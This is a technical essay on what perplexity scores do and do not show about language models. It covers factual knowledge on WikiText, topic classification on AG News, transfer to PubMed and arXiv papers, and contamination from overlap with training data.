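| Knowledge of this game | "1989", "side-scrolling platform", "Nintendo", "launch title", "Game Boy" |
| General knowledge and the words just before | "video game", "handheld game console" |

The boundaries aren't sharp. Anyone who has heard of Mario could guess "Nintendo", and grammar narrows the choice even for "1989", since few kinds of word fit after "is a". The first "Game Boy" in the article may test knowledge, but a model can copy the later ones, so better recall of earlier text can look like better knowledge of the world.

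More than 10 per cent of the tokens in Linked WikiText-2 belong to names, dates and other items linked to the database. Its 60 test articles contain 15,007 mentions of 5,625 different items, so each item occurs nearly three times on average. First mentions probably make up around 4 or 5 per cent of the text, and some of them, such as "video game", are easy to predict.

Suppose first mentions make up 5 per cent of the text, and one model gives each of them three times the probability that another model does. If the two predict the rest equally well, the first model's perplexity will be only about 5 per cent lower. A threefold difference on first mentions is a large difference in knowledge, but slightly better predictions of ordinary words could have the same effect on the score.

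A model can also predict WikiText reasonably well with very little factual knowledge. *Barack's Wife Hillary* reports that an LSTM trained on WikiText-2 gave "PlayStation" a higher probability than "Game Boy" in a sentence about Super Mario Land, even though that sentence was in its training data. The paper also tested models on incomplete statements, such as "Barack Obama was born on", covering six kinds of fact, including birthplaces, spouses and authors.

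The table compares that LSTM with two models that can copy names from the database. The knowledge-graph model also uses the relations between items, for example that Nintendo published Super Mario Land. The third column reports a stricter form of perplexity, which divides the probability of the unknown-word marker among all the words it can replace.

| Model | Perplexity | Perplexity with unknown-word penalty | Facts correct at first guess |
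|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 74.8 | 165.8 | 0.0% |
| Copies names, ignores relations | 76.1 | 144.0 | – |
| Knowledge-graph model | 44.1 | 88.5 | 29.3% |
| GPT-2 small | – | – | 15.3% |

The LSTM has better ordinary perplexity than the name-copying model, but clearly worse perplexity once the penalty applies. A model can lower its ordinary perplexity by predicting that some rare word comes next, even if it doesn't predict which one. The knowledge-graph model scores better than the LSTM in every column, so perplexity and factual accuracy rank those two models the same way.

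Perplexity and factual accuracy rank GPT-2 small and the knowledge-graph model differently. GPT-2 small has a much lower perplexity on WikiText-2 (29.41 against 44.1), yet it completed only about half as many facts correctly. The perplexities come from slightly different versions of the text, and the knowledge-graph model could look up facts in its database. Even so, GPT-2's better predictions must have come largely from something other than the facts in this test. When asked where Bob Dylan was born, GPT-2 began its answer with "New", apparently the start of "New York", while the knowledge-graph model correctly named Duluth.

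*Latent Relation Language Models* (2019) extends this kind of annotation to WikiText-103, with an average of 3.1 ways of writing each item's name. Researchers could use these annotations to report perplexity on names and facts separately.

### Comparing a true sentence with false ones

Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, isolated facts without a database. They took one sentence from each of 2,994 Wikipedia articles and had another language model write three false variants. In one example, a false variant changes the year a man became chief justice of Nauru and Tuvalu from 1985 to 1987. The model under test is given all the preceding text and passes if it assigns the true sentence the highest average log-probability per token, which guessing would achieve 25 per cent of the time.

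This test, Wiki-FACTOR, uses the same quantity as perplexity but compares four nearly identical sentences. They share most of their grammar, style and formatting, so the effects of these on the comparison largely cancel out. However, in a manual check, about 13 per cent of the false variants were not self-consistent, so a model might reject them without knowing the fact. The preceding text may also contain clues.

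Muhlgay and colleagues tested 17 models from three families and measured perplexity on 300 of the same articles. Larger models generally did better within each family, and perplexity and factual accuracy were correlated. But the two measures ranked some pairs of models differently. OPT-66B had a higher perplexity than the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J but a better Wiki-FACTOR score. People who checked text written by the two models also found OPT-66B's more factual.

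None of these models scored above 58 per cent on Wiki-FACTOR. In *Fact or Facsimile?* (2025), newer models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families typically score 60 to 70 per cent on this type of test, and versions fine-tuned to rank search results do worse than the original models. A small model that predicts WikiText a few per cent better than another may or may not have learned more facts. For autoregressive models, testing on Wiki-FACTOR could show whether it has, with little extra work.

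## AG News: predicting the article is different from classifying it

An AG News item has a headline, a short description of the story and one of four labels: World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) built the dataset for *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*. Rout and colleagues describe AG News as "designed to predict the topic label", but the perplexity scores use only what Zheng and colleagues call "the raw text".

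A language model can also classify the items by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the four labels. Classification and perplexity both use the model's probabilities, but a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Short items from a news search engine

According to TensorFlow's catalogue page *ag news*, the text comes from ComeToMyHead, an academic news search engine that has run since July 2004, and its intended research uses include clustering, search and data compression. Gulli's *AG corpus of news articles* (2004), the home page of the full collection, shows that each record has fields for title, description, category and date, but none for the body of the article. The database identifies a record partly by its category, so the same story can apparently appear under two categories. If any such pairs are in AG News, no classifier could label both correctly.

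The full collection has 496,835 articles from more than 2,000 sources. Zhang and colleagues kept the four largest categories and took 30,000 training items and 1,900 test items from each, so random guessing is right 25 per cent of the time. The byte counts in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "ag_news"* imply an average of about 250 bytes per item, or roughly 55 GPT-2 tokens, so a 1,024-token window holds about 19 unrelated items.

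The dataset card lists only training and test splits, but Rout and colleagues call their scores validation perplexities, so they most likely scored the 7,600 test items.

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, the paper on T0, gives a sample item that begins "Wall St. Bears Claw Back Into the Black (Reuters)". "Wall St." is enough to identify its label, Business. "Bears" alone could refer to Chicago's football team, and "(Reuters)" can follow a headline on any topic. Perplexity counts all of these tokens, including "Claw", which is hard to predict and hardly matters for the label. Many items also contain remnants of web formatting, such as "#39;" in place of an apostrophe, which affect perplexity but are almost useless for classification.

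### A second news corpus

The table compares AG News perplexities with those for One Billion Word, the other corpus of general news. The last row comes from Zheng and colleagues, and the other scores come from Rout and colleagues. All figures for diffusion models are upper bounds.

| Model | AG News | One Billion Word |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive baseline | 52.09 | 51.25 |
| ADLM, Rout and colleagues' model | 55.72 | 64.43 |
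| MDLM | 61.15 | 67.01 |
| BD3-LM, a hybrid of the two designs | 61.67 | 60.88 |
| SEDD | 62.09 | 68.20 |
| Zheng and colleagues' compressed model | 78.36 | 80.58 |

Apart from the hybrid, the models rank in the same order on both corpora, as one would expect if AG News perplexity mainly measures how well a model predicts short pieces of news. The autoregressive model also did best on AG News when Zhu and colleagues trained four models on the same 64 billion tokens.

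However, the gap between designs is smaller on AG News, where MDLM's perplexity is 17 per cent above the baseline's, compared with 31 per cent on One Billion Word. ADLM's perplexity is within 7 per cent of the baseline's on AG News, but ADLM has 293 million parameters and MDLM has 170 million, so some of its advantage may come from size.

One recent AG News result depends heavily on which MDLM score it is compared with. In their 2026 paper on a representation-based diffusion model, Hu and colleagues report a perplexity of 61.24 for their own model and 96.20 for MDLM, a reduction of 36 per cent. But Rout and colleagues list 61.15 for MDLM, and compared with that score the new model brings no improvement. Both papers give the same autoregressive score, 52.09, so a reader who checked only that row would not notice the discrepancy.

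### Choosing the most probable label

To classify an item directly, one gives the model the article x and a prompt t, such as "What topic is this news article about?", and looks up the probability of each label as the continuation. If v(y) stands for the words that express label y, the model's answer is

$$\hat{y}_{\text{direct}} = \arg\max_{y}\; \log p\big(v(y) \mid x, t\big)$$

The article appears only as context. The formula doesn't include the probability of the article itself, which is the quantity that perplexity measures.

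The choice of label words affects the result. T0's prompts name the four classes "World politics", "Sports", "Business" and "Science and technology". A label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so "Science and technology" tends to score lower than "Sports" because it has more tokens. Dividing each label's log-probability by its length reduces this problem but can favour long labels whose last words are easy to predict from the first.

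Some label words are also more common than others. One AG News article reports that the number of homeless families in England has passed 100,000. *Harnessing the Intrinsic Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models for Challenging Text Classification* (2024) reports that a zero-shot classifier labelled it Business, but the correct label is World. The invented probabilities below show how a common label word could cause such an error. The third column gives the probabilities when "N/A" replaces the article.

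| Label word | Probability after the article | Probability after "N/A" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.8 |
| World | 0.030 | 0.010 | 3.0 |
| Technology | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.4 |
| Sports | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.1 |

The direct method chooses "Business" because it has the highest probability after the article. But the model gives "Business" an even higher probability after the same prompt with no article, and that bias is the only reason it ranks first. Adding the article lowers the probability of "Business" and triples that of "World", so the model did pick up evidence for the right answer.

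Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, corrects for this preference. It divides each label's probability by the probability the model gives that label after a meaningless input such as "N/A", and picks the label with the highest ratio. In the example it picks "World". With GPT-3 and no worked examples, calibration raised accuracy on AG News from about 44 to about 74 per cent. Its perplexity on the articles stayed the same, because calibration doesn't change the model's parameters.

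In the same year, Holtzman and colleagues described a related problem that they named surface form competition. Several expressions can give the same answer, and they share its probability. After an article about an election abroad, a model might prefer "politics" or "international news" to "World". A classifier that looks up only "World" misses the probability that went to the other expressions. Their remedy scores a label by how much the article raises its probability:

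$$\log \frac{p\big(v(y) \mid x, t\big)}{p\big(v(y) \mid t\big)}$$

The denominator uses the prompt without an article, while calibration uses a dummy article. Neither method adds the probability of "international news" to that of "World". Division helps only to the extent that competing expressions lower the label's probability by a similar factor with and without the article.

The label "World" also doesn't clearly mean international news. *The Benefits of Label-Description Training for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (2023) points out that neither the dictionary definition nor the Wikipedia article for the word covers this sense. The paper's method trains a model on short descriptions of each label, such as related terms, definitions and Wikipedia sentences, so it needs no labelled news items.

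*Harnessing the Intrinsic Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models for Challenging Text Classification* reports the effect by label, using the F1 score, which combines the share of a label's items that a classifier finds with how often it is right when it uses that label. Training on descriptions raised F1 by roughly 20 points for World but only about 4 for Sports. It also corrected the label of the item on homelessness, and that of an item about Kim Jong Il's personality cult, which the zero-shot classifier had put under Sports. The classifier therefore struggled with World at least partly because it did not connect the articles to the right word.

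### Comparing the article's probability under each label

The channel method reverses the question. It puts the label first and measures how probable the article is after it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label given an article is proportional to the probability of the article given the label, multiplied by how common the label is:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{channel}} = \arg\max_{y}\; \big[\log p\big(x \mid v(y)\big) + \log p(y)\big]$$

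The four AG News classes are equal in size, so the last term is the same for each and can be dropped. That leaves the log-likelihood used to compute the article's perplexity, but with a label placed before the text.

A common label word gets no direct advantage here, because the model never has to predict it. Min and colleagues tested this method in 2022 on several datasets, including AG News. Its accuracy varied less with the choice of prompt and worked examples than the direct method's did, and its worst results were better.

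The method needs a separate run over the article for each label, and it can have its own biases. For example, putting "Business" at the start may make "(Reuters)" more probable whatever the article's topic. The method would then count the agency's name as evidence for Business.

The channel method chooses the label under which the article has the lowest perplexity. This is as close as classification gets to perplexity, but a low perplexity overall doesn't ensure the right label. The table gives invented scores from three models for one 55-token article whose correct label is World.

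| Model | Perplexity after "World" | Perplexity after "Business" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.4 | 50.9 | World |
| B | 81.5 | 86.5 | World |
| C | 33.1 | 32.8 | Business |

Model C predicts the article best and is the only one to misclassify it. Model B predicts it worst but gives the right label the highest odds, about 27 to 1 over Business, compared with 5 to 1 for model A. A 3 per cent difference in perplexity produces odds of 5 to 1 because it compounds over 55 tokens. Anything that makes the article easier to predict by the same amount under both labels, such as familiarity with news-agency style, improves perplexity without changing the choice of label.

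### How little the topic contributes to perplexity

An upper limit on the value of the label follows from the number of classes. Let X be the text of an item and Y its label. The average amount by which the label reduces uncertainty about the text is their mutual information, which can't exceed the uncertainty about the label itself:

$$H(X) - H(X \mid Y) = I(X;Y) \le H(Y) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39 \text{ nats}$$

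The label provides at most 1.39 nats of information, or 0.025 nats per token over 55 tokens. If a model already made ideal use of the words in each article, giving it the correct label in advance would lower its perplexity by at most 2.5 per cent, for instance from 52.1 to 50.8. The gap between MDLM and the autoregressive baseline is 0.16 nats per token, or 8.8 nats per article, which is more than six times the most the label could provide.

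The limit doesn't apply to a model that doesn't infer the topic from earlier words. Such a model would predict each new financial term in a business story without using the earlier ones as evidence, and the resulting losses could add up to far more than 1.39 nats.

The topic of an AG News item is easy to detect. One of Zhang and colleagues' simplest classifiers counted how often each of the 50,000 most frequent words occurred and ignored their order. After training on the 120,000 labelled items, it classified 88.8 per cent of the test items correctly. A version that also counted phrases of up to five words, and gave less weight to common ones, reached 92.4 per cent, the highest accuracy of any model they tried on AG News. An LSTM that read the words in order reached 86.1 per cent.

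A model that ignored word order would predict the next word very poorly, yet it can identify the topic of most items. Language models trained on billions of tokens almost certainly pick up the same clues to topic, so most of the difference between their AG News perplexities must come from other things, such as names, phrasing and news agency formatting.

### Perplexity and accuracy measured together

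Neither Rout and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues report classification accuracy on AG News alongside their perplexities. *A Joint Learning Approach for Semi-supervised Neural Topic Modeling* (2022) reports both on AG News, with accuracy for its classifier and perplexity for the whole model. But topic models of this kind ignore word order, so their perplexities aren't comparable with the ones above.

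*Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022) measured both perplexity and accuracy for large autoregressive models, but it compared prompts, not models. It collected many wordings of the AG News question, some handwritten and some automatically generated. It combined each wording with 1,000 examples and calculated the average perplexity of the resulting text, then measured accuracy by taking the highest-scoring of the four labels as the model's answer. A negative correlation in the table means that prompts with lower perplexity tended to give higher accuracy.

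| Model | Average accuracy on AG News (%) | Correlation between perplexity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 31.9 | −0.56 |
| OPT, 30 billion | 49.3 | −0.81 |
| OPT, 175 billion | 57.5 | −0.77 |
| Bloom, 176 billion | 50.3 | −0.44 |

Within one model, then, perplexity is a useful guide to which wording will work, probably because the model handles a question better if it resembles text from its training. This is weak evidence about whether a model with lower perplexity on the articles would classify them better than another model, because here the examples stay the same and only the question changes. The strength of the relationship also varies between models. Perplexity accounts for about 59 per cent of the variation in accuracy for the largest OPT model and about 19 per cent for Bloom.

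The accuracies are low. OPT, with 175 billion parameters, averaged 57.5 per cent, while a classifier based on word counts reached 88.8 per cent. The comparison favours the classifier, which was trained on 120,000 labelled items, while OPT was given no examples. Still, OPT is far better at predicting text, and that didn't make it reliable at choosing the right label word from four.

Newer results from other tasks also show perplexity and accuracy diverging. Zheng and colleagues compared three masked diffusion models: the MDLM teacher, their own compressed version of it, and SDTT, which was produced by an earlier compression method. They fine-tuned all three on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four answer options each. They also measured perplexity on PubMed before any training on that corpus, and accuracy on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing.

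| Model | MMLU loss, before and after | MMLU accuracy, before and after (%) | PubMed perplexity | MRPC accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM teacher | 9.879, 2.814 | 20.6, 25.3 | 42.98 | 59.6 |
| SDTT | 9.773, 2.844 | 21.2, 24.3 | 51.34 | 59.1 |
| Zheng and colleagues' model | 9.960, 2.815 | 21.6, 25.1 | 47.56 | 62.3 |

On MMLU, fine-tuning lowered the loss by about 7 nats for every model, but accuracy rose only to about the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A loss near 10 is close to the 10.8 nats of a uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary, so the models probably learned the format of the questions and answers but not which answers were correct. A model's likelihood can improve greatly and still leave it no better than chance at choosing among four options. For diffusion models, accuracy on such questions also depends on the method used to estimate the likelihood.

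The MRPC scores are too weak to show whether perplexity predicts which model represents meaning best. Zheng and colleagues' model has a PubMed perplexity 11 per cent higher (worse) than its teacher's, but its MRPC accuracy is 2.7 points higher. The validation set has only 408 sentence pairs, so 2.7 points is 11 pairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All three models also score below the 68 per cent they would get by answering "yes" every time.

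## PubMed and arXiv papers: transfer to scientific text

The PubMed and arXiv corpora are the two parts of one dataset, Scientific Papers, which Cohan, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2018) built to train models that summarise long documents. *A Discourse-Aware Attention Model for Abstractive Summarization of Long Documents* explains that earlier summarisation datasets mostly contained news articles of 500 to 700 words. Scientific papers are several times longer, follow a standard structure and have abstracts that serve as ready-made summaries.

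Researchers now use PubMed and arXiv papers to measure how well a model trained on web pages predicts scientific text. But perplexity also depends on the papers' odd formatting and inherent predictability, so it doesn't directly measure how far a model's knowledge transfers.

### How the papers became a dataset

The PubMed papers are biomedical, and the arXiv papers are preprints from physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields. The table takes average lengths from Cohan and colleagues and sizes from Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "scientific_papers"*.

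| | PubMed | arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Average article length | 3,016 words | 4,938 words |
| Average abstract length | 203 words | 220 words |
| Training papers | 119,924 | 203,037 |
| Validation papers | 6,633 | 6,436 |
| Test papers | 6,658 | 6,440 |

Cohan and colleagues discarded very long documents such as theses, very short ones, and any without an abstract or section headings. They converted arXiv's LaTeX source files to plain text, deleted figures and tables, and replaced formulas and citation markers with special tokens. They also removed every section after the conclusion.

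Article lengths still vary enormously. In a copy of the PubMed half on Hugging Face, they range from zero to 826,000 characters, more than 40 times the average. Long papers therefore count for much more than short ones in a perplexity averaged over all tokens.

The validation portions are also large. PubMed's has about 20 million words, roughly 95 times as many as WikiText's, so chance differences between samples of text affect perplexity very little. An average PubMed article fills at least three 1,024-token windows and an average arXiv article at least four, so most windows contain text from a single paper, unlike windows from AG News and One Billion Word.

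### Full articles, not abstracts

Zheng and colleagues describe the PubMed text as abstracts, but the code that prepares it appears to use full articles. A data-loading file for diffusion models on Hugging Face reads the "article" field and deletes the abstract and section titles. A second copy of the file, in a Hugging Face repository for protein models, does the same and takes the papers from the validation split.

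The published perplexities are almost certainly for article bodies without their abstracts. Both files come from later projects, so they are only indirect evidence of what Sahoo and colleagues scored when they added these corpora to the set. But Zheng and colleagues' own MDLM has a PubMed perplexity of 42.98, close to Sahoo and colleagues' 41.89, which would be surprising if one group had scored abstracts and the other full articles.

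### What the model has to predict

The table shows fragments from the two Hugging Face pages and what the detokeniser in the loading code would do to them. The first is from an arXiv paper about mesons, a type of subatomic particle, and the others are from PubMed.

| Text in the dataset | Text after detokenising | Depends on the science | Depends on the formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| pseudoscalar meson @xmath7 are processes of the type @xmath8 , where @xmath9 | pseudoscalar meson @xmath7 are processes of the type @xmath8, where @xmath9 | "pseudoscalar meson" | The three placeholders |
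| ( hb < 12 g / dl ) | (hb < 12 g/dl) | The haemoglobin threshold and its unit | Lower-case "hb" for "Hb" |
| infertility affects 1015% of couples | No change | "infertility" and the rate | A missing dash in "10–15%" |
| unnecessary medical interventions [ 18 ] | unnecessary medical interventions [18] | "medical interventions" | The citation number |

The detokeniser repairs the spacing around commas and brackets, but it can't restore capitals or lost dashes. It also leaves spaces around hyphens, as in "low - risk". The "[18]" comes from the opening sentence of its paper, so it probably stood for references 1 to 8 before the dash disappeared. Another PubMed article begins with "it occurs in more than 50% of patients", so "it" has no antecedent. A model could encode a great deal of medical knowledge and still predict these details badly.

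Each @xmath placeholder stands for a formula. In the arXiv sample, the abstract begins with @xmath0, @xmath1 and @xmath2, and in the article the numbering continues upwards from @xmath7. A model can often predict the next number by counting, which requires no physics.

The placeholders probably make arXiv look easier than it is. GPT-2's tokeniser splits each one into several tokens, and after the first token the fixed part of the pattern is almost certain. Suppose a placeholder takes four tokens with a total loss of 3 nats, and the surrounding prose is exactly as hard to predict as PubMed's. Then one or two placeholders per hundred tokens of prose would lower the autoregressive baseline's perplexity from 49.0, its PubMed score, to 41.7, its arXiv score. The loss of 3 nats is a guess, but the sample article has four placeholders in its first 20 words, so the effect could easily be this large.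 Hiding the formulas may also make some nearby words harder to predict, which would partly offset the effect.

### What a perplexity on new text combines

In the earlier split of cross-entropy into entropy and divergence, the divergence of a left-to-right model is an average over positions in the text:

$$\log \mathrm{PPL} = H(q) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid x_{<i}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big)\Big]$$

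Here q gives the true probability of each next token, p gives the model's probability, and x with the subscript "<i" is the text the model can see before position i. H(q) is the entropy per token. The equation holds on average over a large corpus.

Part of the divergence comes from errors that a small model makes even on web pages like those it was trained on. It makes more errors on scientific papers because their vocabulary, style and formatting differ from its training data. It can reduce some of this added error by adapting to the earlier text in the paper.

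Suppose a paper mentions the gene ENPP1, which the dataset writes as "enpp1", six times in one window. A model's loss might be 15 nats on the first mention and, if it then copies the name, 1 nat on each of the other five. If another model didn't learn from the first mention, its total loss for the window would be 70 nats higher and its perplexity 7 per cent higher. The two models could have learned the same genetics in training and differ only in how well they adapt to the text in the window.

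The equation also shows why scores on two corpora can't be used to rank the corpora by difficulty or by distance from the training data. The baseline's loss is 3.89 nats on PubMed and 3.73 on arXiv. The table shows two hypothetical ways to split these losses.

| | PubMed entropy | PubMed divergence | arXiv entropy | arXiv divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 2.90 | 0.99 | 2.90 | 0.83 |
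| Second possibility | 3.00 | 0.89 | 2.60 | 1.13 |

A model can have lower perplexity on arXiv than on PubMed for two different reasons. The two corpora may be equally unpredictable, with the model fitting arXiv better. Or the model may fit arXiv worse, but arXiv may be predictable enough to make up for it. The published scores can be the same in both cases.

Among the seven corpora, arXiv and PubMed have the baseline's lowest perplexities after WikiText, although Sahoo and colleagues suggest that scientific papers are farther from OpenWebText than most of the others. The papers can be easier to predict even if they are less like web pages, because each gives the model hundreds of words on one subject, whereas the news corpora keep changing subject.

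### Separating the parts

The entropy of a corpus is unknown, but it can't be higher than the loss of the best model tested on it. Training a model on the domain is therefore a practical way to find out how much of another model's loss is avoidable.

Zheng and colleagues did this for PubMed. They trained four diffusion models on web text and then fine-tuned each on the corpus for 5,000 steps. At 72 windows per step, that is about 370 million tokens, or around half a per cent of what their MDLM teacher had already been trained on. Three of the models also appear in the AG News section. The fourth is a compressed version of DUO, a diffusion model that learns to repair text in which some tokens have been replaced with random words instead of blanks.

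| Model | PubMed perplexity before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM teacher | 42.98 | 24.94 | 42% |
| Zheng and colleagues' model | 47.56 | 24.89 | 48% |
| SDTT | 51.34 | 25.60 | 50% |
| DUO, compressed | 56.17 | 27.73 | 51% |

The lowest score, 24.89, is an upper bound on that model's true perplexity, so the entropy of PubMed is at most 3.21 nats per token. The autoregressive baseline's loss is 3.89 nats per token. If both groups scored the same text, at least 0.68 nats of that loss is avoidable, and removing it would roughly halve the baseline's perplexity. The avoidable loss could be much larger, because the fine-tuned models still make errors.

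Fine-tuning also brought the models closer together. The worst perplexity was 31 per cent above the best before fine-tuning and 11 per cent above it afterwards. Zheng and colleagues' model started well behind its teacher and ended level with it. A weak zero-shot score on PubMed therefore didn't mean that a model would be equally weak after a little training on such papers. For someone who plans to fine-tune a model on biomedical text, the fine-tuned scores are more useful than the zero-shot ones.

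PubMed looks about as predictable as web text once a model has been fine-tuned. Sahoo and colleagues' MDLM has a perplexity of at most 23.21 on OpenWebText, and the fine-tuned MDLM reaches 24.94 on PubMed. This suggests that most of the rise in perplexity from web text to PubMed came from unfamiliarity, although the two scores come from different training runs. The scores are also per token, and the tokeniser splits many medical terms into several pieces, the later of which are often easy to predict.

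The experiment can't separate the effect of unfamiliar science from that of unfamiliar formatting, because fine-tuning teaches the model both. One control that could separate them would be to fine-tune a copy of the model on ordinary web pages processed the same way, with lower case and spaced hyphens, and then score it on PubMed. The improvement would show roughly how much of the loss was due to formatting. A simpler check is to report the loss separately for placeholders, numbers, punctuation and ordinary words.

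The effect of adaptation is harder to isolate, because part of the usual fall in loss across a window would occur even for a perfect model, as more context makes the text itself more predictable. Subtracting a fine-tuned model's loss from the web-trained model's loss at the same positions cancels the text's entropy. If the difference is large at the start of a window and small at the end, the web-trained model is adapting to the paper.

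### How losses on different corpora are related

A score from one model gives a single point, while tests on models of many sizes show how losses on different corpora fall together. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that a simple curve, a shifted power law, describes these relationships well. For losses on corpora A and B, it has the form

$$L_B = K\,(L_A - E_A)^{\kappa} + E_B$$

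As models improve, their losses on A and B approach E_A and E_B. K and κ determine how quickly the loss on B falls as the loss on A falls. If κ is 1, the relationship is linear, and the loss on B falls by K nats for each nat that the loss on A falls.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found such curves in three settings:

- the training losses of two models that learned from different datasets with the same amount of computation
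- one model's loss on its training data and on a separate test corpus
- the test losses of two models that learned from different datasets

In some cases the curves predicted losses more accurately than extrapolating from a single dataset did.

Comparing floors could also help separate the parts of a PubMed score. For models trained on web pages, the floor on PubMed includes the papers' entropy and any mismatch with the training data that remains however large the model becomes. For models trained on PubMed, that mismatch should be close to zero. The difference between the two floors would therefore estimate how much training on web pages instead of PubMed adds to the score. The estimate would be uncertain because both floors are extrapolations beyond the models that researchers have trained.

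*LLMs on the Line* (2025) finds that changing the training data has the largest effect on the shape of these curves. Two models trained on the same data to a similar training loss will also have similar losses on other text, even if other parts of their training differ. A good PubMed score may therefore reflect the training data more than the model's design.

When a paper trains every model on OpenWebText, the PubMed and arXiv scores may therefore add little, because among similar models, the ones that predict OpenWebText better should usually predict PubMed and arXiv better too. The two diffusion models that Sahoo and colleagues compare fit this pattern. SEDD's perplexity is 4 per cent higher than MDLM's on OpenWebText, 6 per cent on PubMed and 3 per cent on arXiv. This is only a rough check, because the OpenWebText scores come from models with half as much training.

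The scores that depart from the pattern are more informative. The autoregressive baseline is clearly better than MDLM on OpenWebText but worse on both scientific corpora, so a single curve can't describe both designs. Something other than the training data must be affecting either the models' predictions or how their likelihoods are measured.

*Paloma* (2023), a benchmark that measures perplexity on several hundred kinds of text, gives a broader view of transfer. Loss fell on most of them as models grew, but how closely it followed scale depended on the training data and the text being tested. So did the relationship between loss and performance on practical tasks. The paper therefore warns against finding the domains whose perplexity correlates with a favourite task and then optimising for those.

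A model's perplexity on a domain can fall because it has learned something useful, or because its training data shares superficial features with the test text. For example, adding lower-case text with spaced hyphens to the training data would probably lower perplexity on PubMed without teaching the model any biology. *Paloma* recommends training models at many sizes and on different mixtures of data to distinguish the two causes.

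### What two academic corpora can establish

PubMed and arXiv aren't independent tests, even though they cover different sciences. Across the eight models in Zheng and colleagues' zero-shot table, perplexities on the two corpora have a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.72 for PubMed and AG News and 0.56 for PubMed and One Billion Word. The sample is small and several of the models are closely related, but the models rank in nearly the same order on both scientific corpora. This is to be expected, since both contain long English papers that went through the same processing.

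If two models share a tokeniser and training data, the one that does better on both corpora is better at predicting academic prose in this format. The validation portions are so large that even a difference of 1 or 2 per cent is unlikely to come from the choice of papers, though it could come from variation between training runs. The result is much weaker evidence of transfer in general, because legal documents, computer code and conversations differ from web pages in other ways, and a model that predicts academic prose well may predict them badly.

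The scores also can't show whether a model understands the science. A model that can't read equations could still reach a very low perplexity on arXiv, because Cohan and colleagues removed the figures, tables and formulas from the papers. The test therefore leaves out much of the evidence and nearly all of the mathematics.

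## When the benchmark text was in the training data

Contamination matters more for perplexity than for most tests, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts the text itself. A model that trained on a Wikipedia article in WikiText can score well on it by reproducing it, whereas it would still have to work out the answer to a new question about the article.

### How overlap lowers perplexity

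If a share f of a corpus's tokens comes from text the model saw in training, the score combines two losses:

$$\log \mathrm{PPL} = (1-f)\,\log \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{unseen}} + f\,\log \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{seen}}$$

Suppose a model has a perplexity of 50 on unseen text and 10 on text it saw in training. If 4 per cent of the benchmark was in the training data, the model's perplexity on the whole benchmark falls to 46.9, and if 40 per cent was, it falls to 26.3.

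Transformer-XL, trained on One Billion Word, has a perplexity of 10.11 on validation sentences that nearly match a training sentence and 23.58 on the others. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, since sentences that get copied are often formulaic and easy to predict anyway.

An exact copy of the benchmark text in the training data can help with every token. A near copy, such as an older version of a Wikipedia article or a news agency story with a different opening, helps almost as much, except where the two versions differ. Other text about the same events shares names and facts but little wording. If a 27-token sentence reports a merger, and other reports of the merger in the training data make three of its tokens 2 nats easier to predict each, perplexity on that sentence falls by 20 per cent. That improvement is fair if the test is meant to measure knowledge.

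A model doesn't memorise everything it trains on. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, repeating some up to 256 times. Memorisation depended on how often a text occurred relative to the size of the training corpus. Models could also forget a text that appeared only early in training.

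Small models trained on OpenWebText are more exposed to this problem than their size suggests. OpenWebText imitates WebText, the GPT-2 training data, which is 40 gigabytes, or about 9 billion tokens. The models in these comparisons typically train on many times that amount, so they are trained on each page repeatedly.

### Matching runs of words

The usual way to look for overlap is to search the training data for every n-gram, or run of n consecutive words, in the test text. A small n produces false matches on common phrases, while a large n misses copies with small changes.

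Researchers also summarise the matches differently. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues reported the share of a corpus's 8-word runs that also occur in the training data. For GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) counted a whole test example as overlapping if it shared a single run with any training document. Runs were usually 13 words long and never shorter than 8 for ordinary text. If a 75-word passage shares one 13-word run with a training document, 9 per cent of its 8-word runs match, but the GPT-3 rule flags the entire passage.

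Results for SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia passages, show how much the matching rule matters. Brown and colleagues flagged 94 per cent of its examples. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched the Pile, which also includes Wikipedia, and flagged only 2.8 per cent of a sample of SQuAD passages. It flagged a passage only if at least 80 per cent of its 50-character strings occurred exactly, including capitals and punctuation. The two training sets differ, but the stricter search probably missed many copies that had been edited or formatted differently.

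Formatting is a particular problem for the perplexity corpora because it can hide matches with the training data. Unknown-word markers make up 4.8 per cent of the processed Penn Treebank. If they fall at random, about a third of its 8-word runs and nearly half of its 13-word runs contain at least one marker. Those runs can't match the original newspaper article, even if the model trained on it. The placeholders for formulas in the arXiv papers would hide matches in the same way.

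Searches for exact matches also miss small rewordings. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) found that 10,388 of 32,796 sentences in a speech-recognition test appear word for word in Wikipedia articles in the Pile. The true overlap may be larger, because the search couldn't match "For over one hundred" with "For more than one hundred".

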